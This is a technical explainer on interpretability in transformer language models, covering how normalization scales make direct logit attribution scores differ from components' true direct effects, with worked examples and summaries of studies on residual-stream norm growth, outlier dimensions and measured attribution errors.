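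Usually the removal of a component shrinks the scale, which makes the second factor negative. If the other components supply a positive amount, the score is then higher than the direct effect. The two can even have opposite signs. For a positive target, the direct effect is negative whenever

$$\frac{D}{L} < 1 - \frac{\sigma(r - c)}{\sigma(r)}$$

that is, whenever the component's share of the target is smaller than the fraction by which its removal shrinks the scale. Suppose a head supplies 0.03 of a logit difference of 3, or 1%, and deleting it shrinks the scale by 2%. The logit difference goes from 3 to $2.97/0.98 \approx 3.03$. The head has a positive score, and the model prefers the right token slightly more without it.

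*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such reversals in a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Setting the head's output to zero could raise the logit difference even where the head's direct effect (the paper's term for the score with the original scale) was positive. No later layer could change its output in response, so the reversal had to come from the final normalization.

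When the scale shrinks, every remaining contribution grows by the same factor, including those of components unrelated to the deleted one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) separated this rescaling from genuine responses in GPT-2 small. It deleted a group of heads known to supply the missing name in Wang and colleagues' task, then looked for backup heads that contribute more once the first group is gone. It did this once with recomputed scales and once with the scales recorded in the intact model. The average growth of heads that were not backups was about zero with recomputed scales ($-0.001$) but $-0.030$ with recorded ones, so rescaling had hidden a small decline. The second run froze every LayerNorm, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the final one.

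Baroni and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the second factor is always zero. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to work with a constant in place of each LayerNorm's scale. In the resulting model, the average gap between scores and direct effects was 0.00%, as the identity implies.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, arrive at the same split from a different problem. They ask whether explanations of open models carry over to closed ones, and they delete a sentence from a prompt to see how the log-odds between two answers change. With $r'$ for the stream after the deletion, their decomposition of the change reads

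$$\frac{r}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{r'}{\sigma(r')} = \underbrace{\frac{r - r'}{\sigma(r)}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{r'\,\frac{\sigma(r') - \sigma(r)}{\sigma(r)\,\sigma(r')}}_{\text{indirect}}$$

If $r' = r - c$, the dot product of the first term with $u$ is the direct logit attribution of $c$, and that of the second is the error. Chlenski and colleagues call the first term "direct", which is confusing because the direct effect is the sum of both terms. They note that the second term can be nonzero even when the change is orthogonal to the readout direction, as with $b$. In their experiments, deleting a sentence from the prompt changes the outputs of all the components, so $r'$ comes from a new run of the model, but the algebra holds for any two streams. The second term opposed the first only about half the time. A new prompt can increase or decrease the stream's norm, while deleting a component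 mostly decreases it.

### The error for small components

With RMSNorm the scale is proportional to the length of the stream (ignoring $\epsilon$), so the ratio of the scales is a ratio of lengths. Define

$$p = \frac{r \cdot c}{|r|^2}, \qquad q = \frac{|c|}{|r|}$$

Here $p$ is the component's projection on the stream as a fraction of the stream's length, and $q$ is the component's own relative length. Since $|r - c|^2 = |r|^2 - 2\,r \cdot c + |c|^2$,

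$$\frac{\sigma(r)}{\sigma(r - c)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - 2p + q^2}} \approx 1 + p - \frac{q^2}{2}$$

The approximation holds when $p$ and $q$ are small. LayerNorm obeys the same formulas once the mean has been subtracted from both $r$ and $c$. If $q^2$ is much smaller than $p$, and the component's score is a small part of the target, the identity reduces to

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) - D \approx -L\,\frac{r \cdot c}{|r|^2}$$

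For a target of 15 logits and a head whose projection on the stream is 2% of the stream's length, this gives $-15 \times 0.02 = -0.3$ logits. If the head points exactly along the stream, it supplies 2% of every logit, so its score is 0.3. But deleting it only shortens the stream by 2%, which the normalization undoes, so its direct effect is zero.

The error is smaller if the head also writes a lot in other directions. If its projection is still 2% of the stream's length but its own length is 10%, then $q^2/2$ is 0.005 and the error is about $-15 \times 0.015 = -0.23$. For a component at right angles to all the others, $r \cdot c = |c|^2$, so $p = q^2$ and the simple formula gives twice the true error. For $b$, the simple formula gives $-3.84$, which is close to the exact $-4$ only by coincidence, because $b$ has 80% of the stream's length and is too long for the expansion to apply.

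These formulas also explain why deleting a component usually shrinks the scale. The scale grows only if $r \cdot c$ is less than $|c|^2/2$, which requires the component to point against the sum of the others. A component orthogonal to that sum still adds length, so deleting it shrinks the scale. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* studied another last-layer head of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Zeroing the head shrank the scale on all of these tokens, but replacing its output with one from another text shrank it on only 91%. This difference is expected because the replacement adds length of its own.

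A single neuron writes much less than a head, so its error should be correspondingly small. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), a study of how GPT-2 small chooses an end year later than a start year, compared the two measures for the three most important neurons of one MLP layer. The first measure multiplied each neuron's output by the unembedding. The second was the direct effect of replacing that output with one from other prompts. The patterns over possible years were essentially identical and differed only in magnitude. This fits the identity, but the comparison can't test the size of the error because the first measure doesn't divide by the scale.

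### What the error does to the choice between tokens

Removing $b$ also raises the logit of B, from 4.8 to 8. The error is $-3.2$ for B and $-4$ for A. Most of this error is common to both tokens and cancels in the logit difference, which rises from 1.2 to 2. The direct effect of $b$ on the logit difference is $-0.8$, but its score is still 0. If A and B are the whole vocabulary, removing $b$ raises the probability of A from 77% to 88%.

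The error on a single logit depends partly on an arbitrary choice, because adding the same vector to every token's readout direction shifts all the logits by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. If that vector is $(10/\sqrt{2}, 0)$, the logits of A and B become 12 and 10.8, and the direct effect of $b$ on A becomes $12 - 20 = -8$. The error doubles, but the model's predictions and the direct effect on the logit difference, $-0.8$, stay the same. An error quoted for a raw logit therefore means little without the logit's value, and a logit difference is better for judging how much a frozen scale matters.

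The identity also shows what survives the error. Without bias terms, the logit of token $t$ after the removal is

$$\frac{\sigma(r)}{\sigma(r - c)}\,\bigl(z_t - s_t\bigr)$$

where $s_t$ is the component's frozen-scale score for that token. The factor in front is positive and the same for all tokens, so it can't reorder them. To find out which token would come out on top without a certain head, with all other components fixed, a researcher can subtract the head's scores from the logits and read off the ranking. The answer is exact. Only the margin between the tokens is wrong, and the same factor corrects it.

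Bias terms break this guarantee because the scale doesn't divide them. Suppose the stream contributes 6 to A's logit and 4.8 to B's, and a LayerNorm's bias adds 1 to B's, for totals of 6 and 5.8. Doubling the scale changes the totals to 3 and 3.4, so B overtakes A.

### The gradient through the normalization

Removing a component entirely is a large intervention. For small changes to the stream, the relevant quantity is the derivative of the normalization. After folding, RMSNorm multiplies $r/|r|$ by $\sqrt{d}$, and the quotient rule gives

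$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r_j}\frac{r_i}{|r|} = \frac{\delta_{ij}}{|r|} - \frac{r_i r_j}{|r|^3}$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. With $\hat r = r/|r|$ for the direction of the stream, the matrix of all these derivatives, the Jacobian, is

$$J = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{|r|}\left(I - \hat r \hat r^{\top}\right) = \frac{1}{\sigma(r)}\left(I - \hat r \hat r^{\top}\right)$$

The matrix in brackets is a projection that removes the part of a change parallel to the stream. The factor in front rescales the rest. This restates, for small changes, the property that doubling the stream has no effect. The same holds for LayerNorm after mean subtraction, which also removes the direction with all entries equal. A frozen scale replaces the projection with the identity matrix, so $J$ becomes $I/\sigma(r)$, which removes no direction.

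The difference between these matrices matters for attribution because the projection deletes the direction of the sum that the scores divide up. By one measure, though, the difference is tiny. Everett compared the matrices in untrained networks of width 256 to test whether the projection explains why gradients in deep post-norm networks collapse onto a few directions. The projection accounted for at most 0.4% of the full number of directions, about one in 256.

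The gradient of the target is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial r} = \frac{1}{\sigma(r)}\bigl(u - (u \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r\bigr)$$

and multiplying it by a component's output gives that component a score of

$$g(c) = D - L\,\frac{r \cdot c}{|r|^2} = D - Lp$$

The gradient score is the frozen-scale score plus the small-component error, so it is a first-order estimate of the direct effect. In the example, the gradient for A is $(1.28, -0.96)$, compared with $(2, 0)$ when the scale is frozen. The gradient scores are $1.28 \times 3 = 3.84$ for $a$ and $-0.96 \times 4 = -3.84$ for $b$.

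The frozen-scale scores sum to $L$, and the fractions $p$ sum to 1 because the components sum to $r$. The gradient scores therefore always sum to $L - L = 0$, up to the effect of $\epsilon$. When $L$ isn't zero, a component's gradient score can be written as $L(D/L - p)$, so for a positive target it is positive if the component's share of the target is larger than its share of the stream. GPT-2 small has well over a hundred components, so most of the corrections $pL$ may be tiny, but together they always add up to the whole target.

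In *Simulated Adoption*, Zhang and Lin (2026) use the same two terms to study how models go along with a false claim in the prompt. In Qwen-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B, they measured how the false claim changed the residual stream and lowered the logit of the correct answer. They call the first term semantic alignment and the second norm correction. When the change points directly opposite to the stream, the two terms cancel, so shortening the stream without changing its direction can't lower the logit.

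Zhang and Lin go too far when they conclude from this that the lost logits can't come from subtracting the correct answer's feature. Subtracting a feature shortens the stream without turning it only if the feature makes up nearly the whole stream, as their model assumes. In the two-entry example, subtracting $a$ removes all 6 logits of A.

Their other derivation shows the limits of the gradient. If the stream consists of a correct signal, and the prompt adds something orthogonal to both that signal and the correct answer's readout direction, the first-order change in the answer's logit is zero. The exact logit falls by a factor of

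$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (|\Delta|/|r|)^2}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the addition. The two-entry model is an instance. Before $b$ arrives, the stream is $(3, 0)$ and A has a logit of 10. Adding $b$, which is 4/3 as long, divides it by 5/3 and leaves 6. Zhang and Lin tested whether this kind of dilution explains the lost logits in real models. On average, the ratio of the original stream's length to the new one's was 0.978 in Llama, about 1.01 in Qwen and 1.06 in GLM. Only Llama's stream grew, and a growth of about 2% can't take a strongly positive logit to near zero, as the false claims often did. The change in direction has to account for most of the loss.

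### Value and sensitivity

The example now has three sets of scores for the logit of A:

| Component | Frozen-scale score | Gradient times component | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 6 | 3.84 | 6 |
| $b$ | 0 | −3.84 | −4 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 2 |

The frozen-scale scores divide up the logit of A, which is 6, and attribute all of it to $a$. Gradient scores measure sensitivity. If $a$ grows by 1%, the logit of A rises by about 0.038, and if $b$ grows by 1%, it falls by about the same amount. If both grow by 1%, the logit doesn't change, which is why the gradient scores have to sum to zero. A direct effect measures how much the logit changes when one component is removed completely. These are three different quantities, and a researcher who reads a frozen-scale score as an effect will wrongly conclude that $b$ doesn't matter to the logit of A.

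A large value can go with a small effect for reasons unrelated to the scale. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) looked for heads that find a relevant sentence in a long text. They scored each head by what it writes in the direction of the answer's unembedding vector, comparing what came from the relevant sentence with what came from the rest of the text. Some heads contributed strongly to the answer's logit, but mostly from the rest of the text. Disabling up to 50 of these heads hurt the answers no more than disabling random ones. To disable a head, they replaced its query vector, which determines where the head attends, with that vector's average. A contribution that is much the same on every prompt could have survived this, and later layers could have compensated.

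*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) treats the difference between the first two columns as a defect of gradients. It describes normalization as a "zero-sum dynamic" in which one component's growth shrinks the others, and argues that ordinary gradients therefore underestimate how much a component matters. It proposes freezing the scale in the backward pass. In the example, this corrects the score of $a$ from 3.84 to 6, its direct effect. But it also moves the score of $b$ from $-3.84$ to 0, although the direct effect of $b$ is $-4$, because freezing the scale removes the compensation even where that is a component's entire effect.

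Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, work out when each version predicts the result of a change better. Their subject is attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate what would happen if a researcher swapped one activation for another. They reduce the model to the function $r/|r|$ and measure how far each prediction lands from the true normalized vector. If the new stream is $r'$, the frozen scale gives an error of

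$$\left|\frac{|r'|}{|r|} - 1\right|$$

which depends only on the two lengths. A change that shortens the stream by 2% without turning it gives an error of 0.02 with a frozen scale and none with the gradient. A change that turns the stream by 90 degrees and keeps its length reverses the result: the frozen scale is exact, and the gradient misses by 1, the full length of the normalized vector. Kramár and colleagues conclude that freezing generally hurts when the change is small compared with the stream, as it is for almost all single components, and probably helps when a researcher replaces the whole stream with an unrelated one of similar length. They offer this as a geometric argument and did not test it in experiments.

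Their measure counts errors in all directions, whereas a logit depends on only one direction. Removing $b$ from the two-entry model changes the normalized stream to $(1, 0)$. The frozen scale predicts $(0.6, 0)$, an error of 0.4, and the gradient predicts $(0.984, 0.512)$, an error of 0.51, so the frozen scale is closer by distance. But token A's logit depends only on the first entry. Its true value is 10, and the gradient predicts 9.84 while the frozen scale predicts 6.

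## How residual-stream norm growth affects the scale

In most pre-norm models, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the final scale depends largely on the components that increase the norm most.

Because the components sum to $r$, the squared length splits among them exactly:

$$|r|^2 = \sum_i r \cdot c_i$$

Each component's share of the total is the fraction $p$ from the error formula. The share is large if the component's output has a large norm and points in a similar direction to the final stream.

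### Growth in GPT-2 XL

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL and measured the norm of the residual stream after each of its 48 layers. Between layers 5 and 41, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer, or nearly fivefold in total. The same rate over all 48 layers would give a factor of about eight. They also tested other models, including some from the OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, and most had long stretches of exponential growth. In GPT-2 small, the growth was faster than exponential.

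The growth of the residual stream's norm needs an explanation because each layer reads a normalized copy of the stream, so a larger norm doesn't by itself produce a larger output. Heimersheim and Turner considered two possibilities. Later layers could have larger weights, or the stream could have some property that survives normalization and increases the size of the outputs, such as the number of features present.

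For attention, they measured the matrix that each of a layer's 25 heads applies to the vectors it reads. The size of these matrices grew with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. For the MLPs, they fed random vectors of standard size into every layer, so that any growth had to come from the weights. The outputs grew at the observed rate between layers 30 and 43. Both results support the explanation that weights grow with depth, but they leave much unexplained. Random inputs produced much larger outputs than real text, about five times larger for attention. None of the individual MLP weight matrices grew at the expected rate, although the fraction of active neurons grew exponentially from layer 5 to about layer 20.

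For attribution, the direction of the outputs matters more than the cause of their growth. An output at right angles to the stream has to be 30% as long as the stream to lengthen it by 4.5%, since $1.045^2 \approx 1 + 0.30^2$. An output that points along the stream has to be only 4.5% as long. Heimersheim and Turner calculated that outputs of the observed size would produce far too little growth if they were at right angles, so they must point partly along the stream. This kind of alignment with the final stream makes a small component's score differ from its direct effect.

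Their favoured guess is that models learn to grow the norm because old features are easier to outweigh than to cancel. To erase a vector $v$, a later layer has to write $-v$ at the right length, but it reads only a normalized copy of the stream, so it would have to predict the scale. If each layer instead writes 4.5% more than the last, old information fades without any layer needing the stream's length. One difficulty is that training often includes weight decay, which penalizes large weights. In a later note, they point out that this penalty often isn't applied to the normalization gains, which can then supply the growth without being penalized.

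*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) also suggests the gains as a possible cause of the growth and offers a geometric reason for it. If $L$ layers write independent vectors of length 1, the sum has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$, so the next layer must write a vector of about that length to change the stream substantially.

Which components set the scale depends on how the growth is spread over the layers. If an embedding and 48 layer outputs all have equal length and are at right angles to one another, the stream's norm grows sevenfold. Each term supplies 2% of the final squared length, and the last ten layers together supply 20%. If the norm instead grows by a steady 4.5% per layer, the last ten layers supply 59% when their combined output is at right angles to the earlier stream, and 36% when it points in the same direction as the earlier stream.

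In some models from EleutherAI, the group that trained Pythia, the norm falls in places instead of growing. This surprised Heimersheim and Turner, who suggested that these models predict the scale well enough to cancel old features after all. A commenter on their post replied that all the falls come in the last two layers, just before the final normalization. The commenter suspected that the models' different tokenizer and unembedding were the cause, but conceded that the first layer should then look odd too and mostly doesn't. Whatever the cause, if the last layer shortens the stream, deleting it makes the scale larger. For a positive remaining target, the layer's score is then lower than its direct effect instead of higher.

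### Growth in newer models

Later work confirms the growth in pre-norm models but does not establish a universal rate. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, trained a Llama-style model with 130 million parameters and found that the variance of the stream, which is the square of the LayerNorm scale, accumulated with depth. Their abstract describes exponential growth, but their theorem, which assumes independent, normally distributed activations and weights, only places the variance between linear and exponential growth. If the variance grew linearly, the scale would grow like $\sqrt{L}$.

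In pre-norm models, the variance of the residual stream grows linearly with depth before training, and training seems to move this growth towards exponential. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, tracked a model with 1.5 billion parameters over its first 6.3 billion tokens and found that the growth became exponential as training enlarged the layers' outputs. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), deeper models of the same width had a higher variance at the last layer. By October 2026, *LayerRoPE* (2026) described the growth as well known.

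Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, on ten maths problems. The stream grew rapidly, while the layers' outputs seemed to grow more slowly. Relative to the stream, the outputs shrank around the middle of the network and grew again in the last few layers. The outputs pointed partly against the stream through much of the first half of the network and partly along it in the second half.

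These comparisons use the stream at each layer, whereas the scale depends on the final stream. The two are probably similar late in a network. Sun, Song and colleagues found that the angle between neighbouring layers' streams in Llama 2 13B approached zero over the final third of the layers. Late layers in such models therefore probably have positive projections on the final stream, even where each projection is small.

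The residual stream grows more slowly in models that normalize each layer's output before adding it, such as Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. Kim and colleagues argue that each addition then raises the variance by a roughly constant amount, so the variance grows linearly with depth. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves the looser limit that the variance can grow at most quadratically with depth, whereas ordinary pre-norm has no such limit. Growth is linear when the outputs are at right angles, because their squared lengths add, and quadratic when they all point the same way, because their lengths add. The gain of each output normalization still sets how much that layer can write, so a layer with a large gain can dominate.

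Other designs replace the plain sum. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes one used in Kimi K3, an open-weight model from 2026 that groups its 93 layers into eight blocks. Its layers read a learned, weighted mixture of the embedding and the blocks' outputs. In small pilot models, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that such a mixture cut the average largest activation from 97.9 to 38.9. Attribution in such a model has to multiply each component's output by its weight in the mixture, because the raw outputs do not add up to the vector that the model uses.

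### Early components and the logit lens

An early component's output stays in the stream at its original size while the stream grows around it. At the rate measured in GPT-2 XL, a vector written at layer 5 has about a fifth of its original relative size by layer 41, and its score shrinks accordingly. An early head with a low score can still be important, because later layers read its output when it made up more of the stream, and a direct score leaves out its effects through those layers.

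The logit lens, by contrast, normalizes the stream at each layer with that layer's own scale. The change in its reading from one layer to the next therefore differs from the layer's frozen-scale score. To see by how much, take the two-entry model again, in which the logit of A is $10\,r_1/|r|$, and let an embedding and two layers write to the stream:

| Component | Output | Stream afterwards | Length | Logit lens reading for A | Change in reading | Frozen-scale score |
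|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (4, 3) | (4, 3) | 5 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Layer 1 | (2, 5) | (6, 8) | 10 | 6 | −2 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | (10, 4) | (16, 12) | 20 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

Both of the last two columns sum to the final logit of 8, but they divide it very differently. Layer 1 writes towards A and has a positive score, yet the reading falls when it writes. Writing $\ell_k$ for the reading after layer $k$, $c_k$ for that layer's output and $\sigma_k$ for the scale after it, the change is

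$$\ell_k - \ell_{k-1} = \frac{u \cdot c_k}{\sigma_k} - \ell_{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_{k-1}}{\sigma_k}\right)$$

The first term is the layer's own contribution towards A, measured with the scale at that point. The second is the amount by which earlier contributions shrink because the residual stream's norm has grown. For layer 1 this gives $2 - 4 = -2$.

At the last layer, $\sigma_k$ is the final scale, so the first term is the layer's frozen-scale score, 5. The whole change, 2, is the layer's direct effect, because deleting the last layer leaves the stream to which the lens was applied one step earlier. For earlier layers, the change is in general neither the frozen-scale score nor the direct effect.

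A falling curve is therefore weak evidence that a layer suppresses a token. If the stream grows by 4.5% per layer, a layer that writes nothing towards a token with a logit of 10 lowers the reading to 9.57, and ten such layers lower it to 6.4. Dividing the stream at every layer by the final scale gives a curve whose steps equal the frozen-scale scores. In the earlier example, this gives readings of 2, 3 and 8. With RMSNorm, this division changes the confidence at each layer but keeps the tokens in the same order as in the ordinary logit lens.

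In the example, deleting an output lowers the scale by roughly the same percentage as its projection on the final stream. The projections of the embedding, layer 1 and layer 2 are 25%, 23% and 52% of the stream's length. Deleting the embedding lowers the scale by 25%, deleting layer 1 lowers it by 22%, and deleting layer 2, the last and largest output, cuts it in half.

### The first token and outlier dimensions

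The residual stream often behaves differently at the first token, where its norm can be much larger than at other positions. Many attention heads also place much of their attention on this token, a pattern known as an attention sink. Baroni and colleagues measured norms in GPT-2 Medium on 1,000 sequences and found that attention in layer 3 raised the first token's norm from about 500 to 3,600, close to ten times the norm at other positions. The size of the jump varies widely in newer models. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports a peak of 310 times the usual size at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, but only 11 times at layer 7 of Gemma-3-12B.

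Heimersheim and Turner left the first position out of their averages because its norm grew very fast at first and then stopped following the trend. Their prompts all began with the same end-of-text token. A first token can attend only to itself, so the residual stream at that position was the same in every text. They suspect that the model can therefore cancel old values there, which is hard to do elsewhere.

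Most of the extra length lies in a few entries of the vector. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel with first finding such outlier dimensions, in GPT-2 in 2021. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found three in each model it studied, with values of about 3,000. They are entries 447, 378 and 138 in GPT-2, and entries 788, 1384 and 4062 in Llama.

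A single entry of this size can set the scale. Suppose one entry in a 768-entry vector is 3,000 and the rest are 1. The root mean square is then 108 instead of 1, and the other 767 entries together contribute less than 0.01% of the squared length. A component that writes only to the large entry then controls the divisor of every score, even if the readout direction gives that entry almost no weight.

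Such a spike does not always last until the final normalization. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the largest entries through several Llama and Qwen models and found that they rise sharply, stay level through most of the network and fall near the end. One or two early blocks write the huge values, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by writing values of the same size with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks when attention and feed-forward (MLP) blocks are counted separately, block 4 adds the spike and block 62 removes it. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) gives nearly the same span for this model, from the second layer's feed-forward block to the last layer's. Mid-network norms in these models are therefore a poor guide to the final scale at those tokens.

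In GPT-2, some of the excess norm seems to persist to the final normalization. When Baroni and colleagues trained GPT-2 towards a uniform scale there, they excluded the first token and all end-of-text tokens from the target value because the variance at these positions was consistently higher.

Cancellation causes a different problem, because deleting one of the two blocks leaves the other's output in place. Suppose an early block writes 1,000 into one entry and the last block writes −1,000, so that the final stream has an ordinary length of 20. Deleting the last block leaves the spike in the stream, which makes the scale about 50 times larger and shrinks all the remaining contributions to 2% of their former size. The last block's direct effect is then nearly the whole logit, even if its score is zero. In Llama 3 8B, the last block is the one that removes the spike. The problem affects the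 few tokens that have spikes, usually including the first, and not the end of an ordinary prompt.

### Why each position needs its own scale

Norms also differ among ordinary tokens. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that a layer can't adjust its output to these differences, because the normalization at its input removes them. The layer can match its output to the stream's norm only on average across tokens, so the output is too small relative to the stream when the norm is unusually large and too large when the norm is unusually small.

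Using one scale for a whole prompt therefore gives wrong scores. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, with a final scale of 100 at the first and 10 at the other nine. The average is 19. Dividing by 19 at the last position makes every score there 53% of its correct value, so the total is also 53% of the logit. Leaving the first token out of the average removes the error in this example, but some would remain in a real prompt because the other nine scales would differ from each other.

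To measure how much a component typically changes the scale, a researcher should compute the ratio of the scales with and without it at each position, then average the ratios. If the researcher averages the scales before taking the ratio, a few residual streams with very large norms can dominate the result.

### Two plots to check a model

The first plot shows the norm of the residual stream after each layer, on a logarithmic axis, at the position whose prediction is being studied. A straight rising line means the norm grows by a constant percentage per layer. A drop at the end means the last layers cancel part of the existing stream. The first token needs its own line because including it in an average can hide the pattern at the other positions.

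The second plot has one bar for each component, showing its share $p_i = r \cdot c_i / |r|^2$ of the final squared length. With LayerNorm, $r$ and every $c_i$ must be mean-centered first. The bars must sum to 1, and a different total means a component is missing or comes from the wrong position. Negative bars mark components that point against the final stream.

The bars are most useful next to the scores, because a small component's error is roughly $-p_i$ times the target. With $p_i = 0.02$ and a logit difference of 3, the error is about −0.06, which hardly matters for a head that scores 0.5 but is larger in magnitude than a score of 0.05. For the lower-scoring head, the researcher should compute the direct effect from the recorded vectors, which doesn't require running the model again.

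## How large the error is in trained models

Two studies measured the error and got very different results. In one, the frozen-scale scores of GPT-2's attention heads differ from the heads' direct effects by about 49% on average. In the other, which deletes sentences from prompts, the rescaling amounts to 6–16% of the frozen-scale term. The studies divide by different quantities, remove different things and measure effects on different targets.

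### Every attention head in GPT-2 Small

Baroni and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from The Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books and code. They left out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, their fine-tuning data, because such tokens (tabs, for instance) gave unusually high losses. For each of the 144 heads, they computed the frozen-scale score and the direct effect on the logit of the correct next token.

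Their measure is the normalized mean absolute error. With $D_i$ for a score and $\mathrm{DE}_i$ for the matching direct effect, it is

$$\mathrm{NMAE} = \frac{\sum_i |D_i - \mathrm{DE}_i|}{\sum_i |\mathrm{DE}_i|} \times 100\%$$

Someone who guessed that no head had any direct effect would get 100%, because the numerator would equal the denominator. The scores do about twice as well as that guess:

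| Model | Error | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| After fine-tuning that removed LayerNorm | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

The error identity implies the zero in the last row, but the zero is still a useful check on the code because a mishandled bias would have left a gap. The middle row is a control model that had the same 300 steps of fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorms. Its average error rose by nine points, so fine-tuning alone doesn't remove the error. The intervals overlap widely, but the result is a reason not to treat 49% as a constant of the architecture.

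The intervals that Baroni and colleagues call 95% confidence intervals are surprisingly wide for the sampling error of an average over half a million positions. A figure in their online summary shows the error for each head, so the intervals probably describe how much the heads differ from one another.

The description of the experiment doesn't specify whether the logits were centred, and centring could change the percentage considerably. For example, suppose a head scores 0.5 for a logit of 15 and supplies 2% of the stream's squared length. Its error is about −0.3, which leaves a direct effect of 0.2, so the error is 150% of the effect. Adding one vector, orthogonal to the head's output, to every token's readout direction can raise the logit to 45 without changing the model's probabilities. The score is still 0.5, but the error grows to −0.9 and the direct effect becomes −0.4, so the error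 is now 225% of the effect.

### Why heads differ so much

The formula for small components explains why one percentage can't describe all heads. The error is about $-Lp$, where $L$ is the target and $p$ is the head's share of the stream's squared length. Let $k$ be the head's share of the target divided by its share of the stream, $k = (D/L)/p$. Then

$$\mathrm{DE} \approx D - Lp = Lp\,(k - 1), \qquad \frac{|\mathrm{DE} - D|}{|\mathrm{DE}|} \approx \frac{1}{|k - 1|}$$

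For a target of 10 logits and a head with 2% of the stream, this gives:

| $k$ | Score | Direct effect | Error relative to direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 200% |
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 100% |
| −1 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 50% |

The error is 0.2 logits in every row, and only the direct effect changes. This agrees with a footnote by Baroni and colleagues, who found no consistent proportion between the errors and the effects. They therefore averaged the two separately instead of averaging a ratio for each sample.

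An average error of 49% can therefore include some heads whose scores are nearly exact and others whose scores have the wrong sign. Judging by the formula, the heads that researchers single out for a task probably have errors well below the average, because their scores are usually large. The published figure is an average over all heads on ordinary text, and Baroni and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on the heads of a known circuit.

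### Sentences removed from a prompt

Chlenski and colleagues used BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, each paired with a passage of text. They took 3,270 prompts and deleted one sentence at a time, including sentences in the instructions, for 27,516 deletions in all. After each deletion they reran the model and recorded the change in the log-odds of "true" against "false" at the position where the answer begins. They had access to the internals of five of their models: four versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B.

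They split each change into a frozen-scale term and a rescaling term. The rescaling term was 6.0% to 16.2% as large as the frozen-scale term, apparently depending on the model. They found no clear trend with model size above three billion parameters, and Llama's ratio was in the middle of the Qwen models' ratios. The rescaling term opposed the frozen-scale term in only about half of the cases, so they consider it unlikely to bias their comparisons in one direction.

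The rescaling also didn't carry over from one model to another. When the same sentence was deleted in a representative pair of models, the sizes of the resulting changes in the normalized stream had a squared correlation of 0.86 between the models. The squared correlation for the rescaling term was only 0.07, so the rescaling in one model barely predicts the rescaling in the other.

The split is slightly inexact because Chlenski and colleagues added up the probabilities of nine spellings of each answer, such as "true", "True" and "TRUE". The log-odds of two such sums is only approximately linear in the normalized stream, whereas it would be exactly linear for two single tokens.

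### Why the figures differ

Part of the gap comes from the studies' different denominators. Baroni and colleagues divide by the direct effect, which includes the error, while Chlenski and colleagues divide by the frozen-scale term, which doesn't. Suppose the direct effects average 100 units in size and the errors 49. The frozen-scale terms must then average between 51 and 149 units, since each differs from its direct effect by the error. Measured as Chlenski and colleagues do, the error in GPT-2 is therefore between 33% and 96%. Even the lower end of the interval, 29.92%, converts to at least 23%, which is still above 16.2%.

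Something else must account for the rest. Neither study varied the other differences one at a time, so what follows is inference.

The relative error is most likely smaller for deleted sentences than for deleted heads because deleting a sentence alters what every layer writes, and a sentence that contains the answer can push many components in the same direction. The frozen-scale term is then large compared with the effect of the change in scale. A single head often adds little to the correct token's logit, but removing it still shrinks the scale. Suppose the scale changes by 2% in both cases. If deleting a sentence changes the log-odds by 1 through the frozen-scale term and the remaining log-odds are 5, the rescaling changes them by 0.1, or 10% of that term. If a deleted head had a score of 0.5 and the remaining logit is 15, the error is 0.3, or 60% of the score.

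The error also depends on the target, because it is proportional to what remains of the target after the component is removed. When a model is undecided between two answers, their log-odds can be close to zero, which leaves almost nothing to rescale. In Llama 3.1 8B, the log-odds stayed between −10 and 10 on BoolQ. However, using a logit difference does not always reduce the relative error. In the two-entry model, switching from the logit of A to the difference between A and B shrinks the error for component $b$ to a fifth, but the error is still 100% of the component's direct effect because direct logit attribution gives $b$ a score of 0 for both targets.

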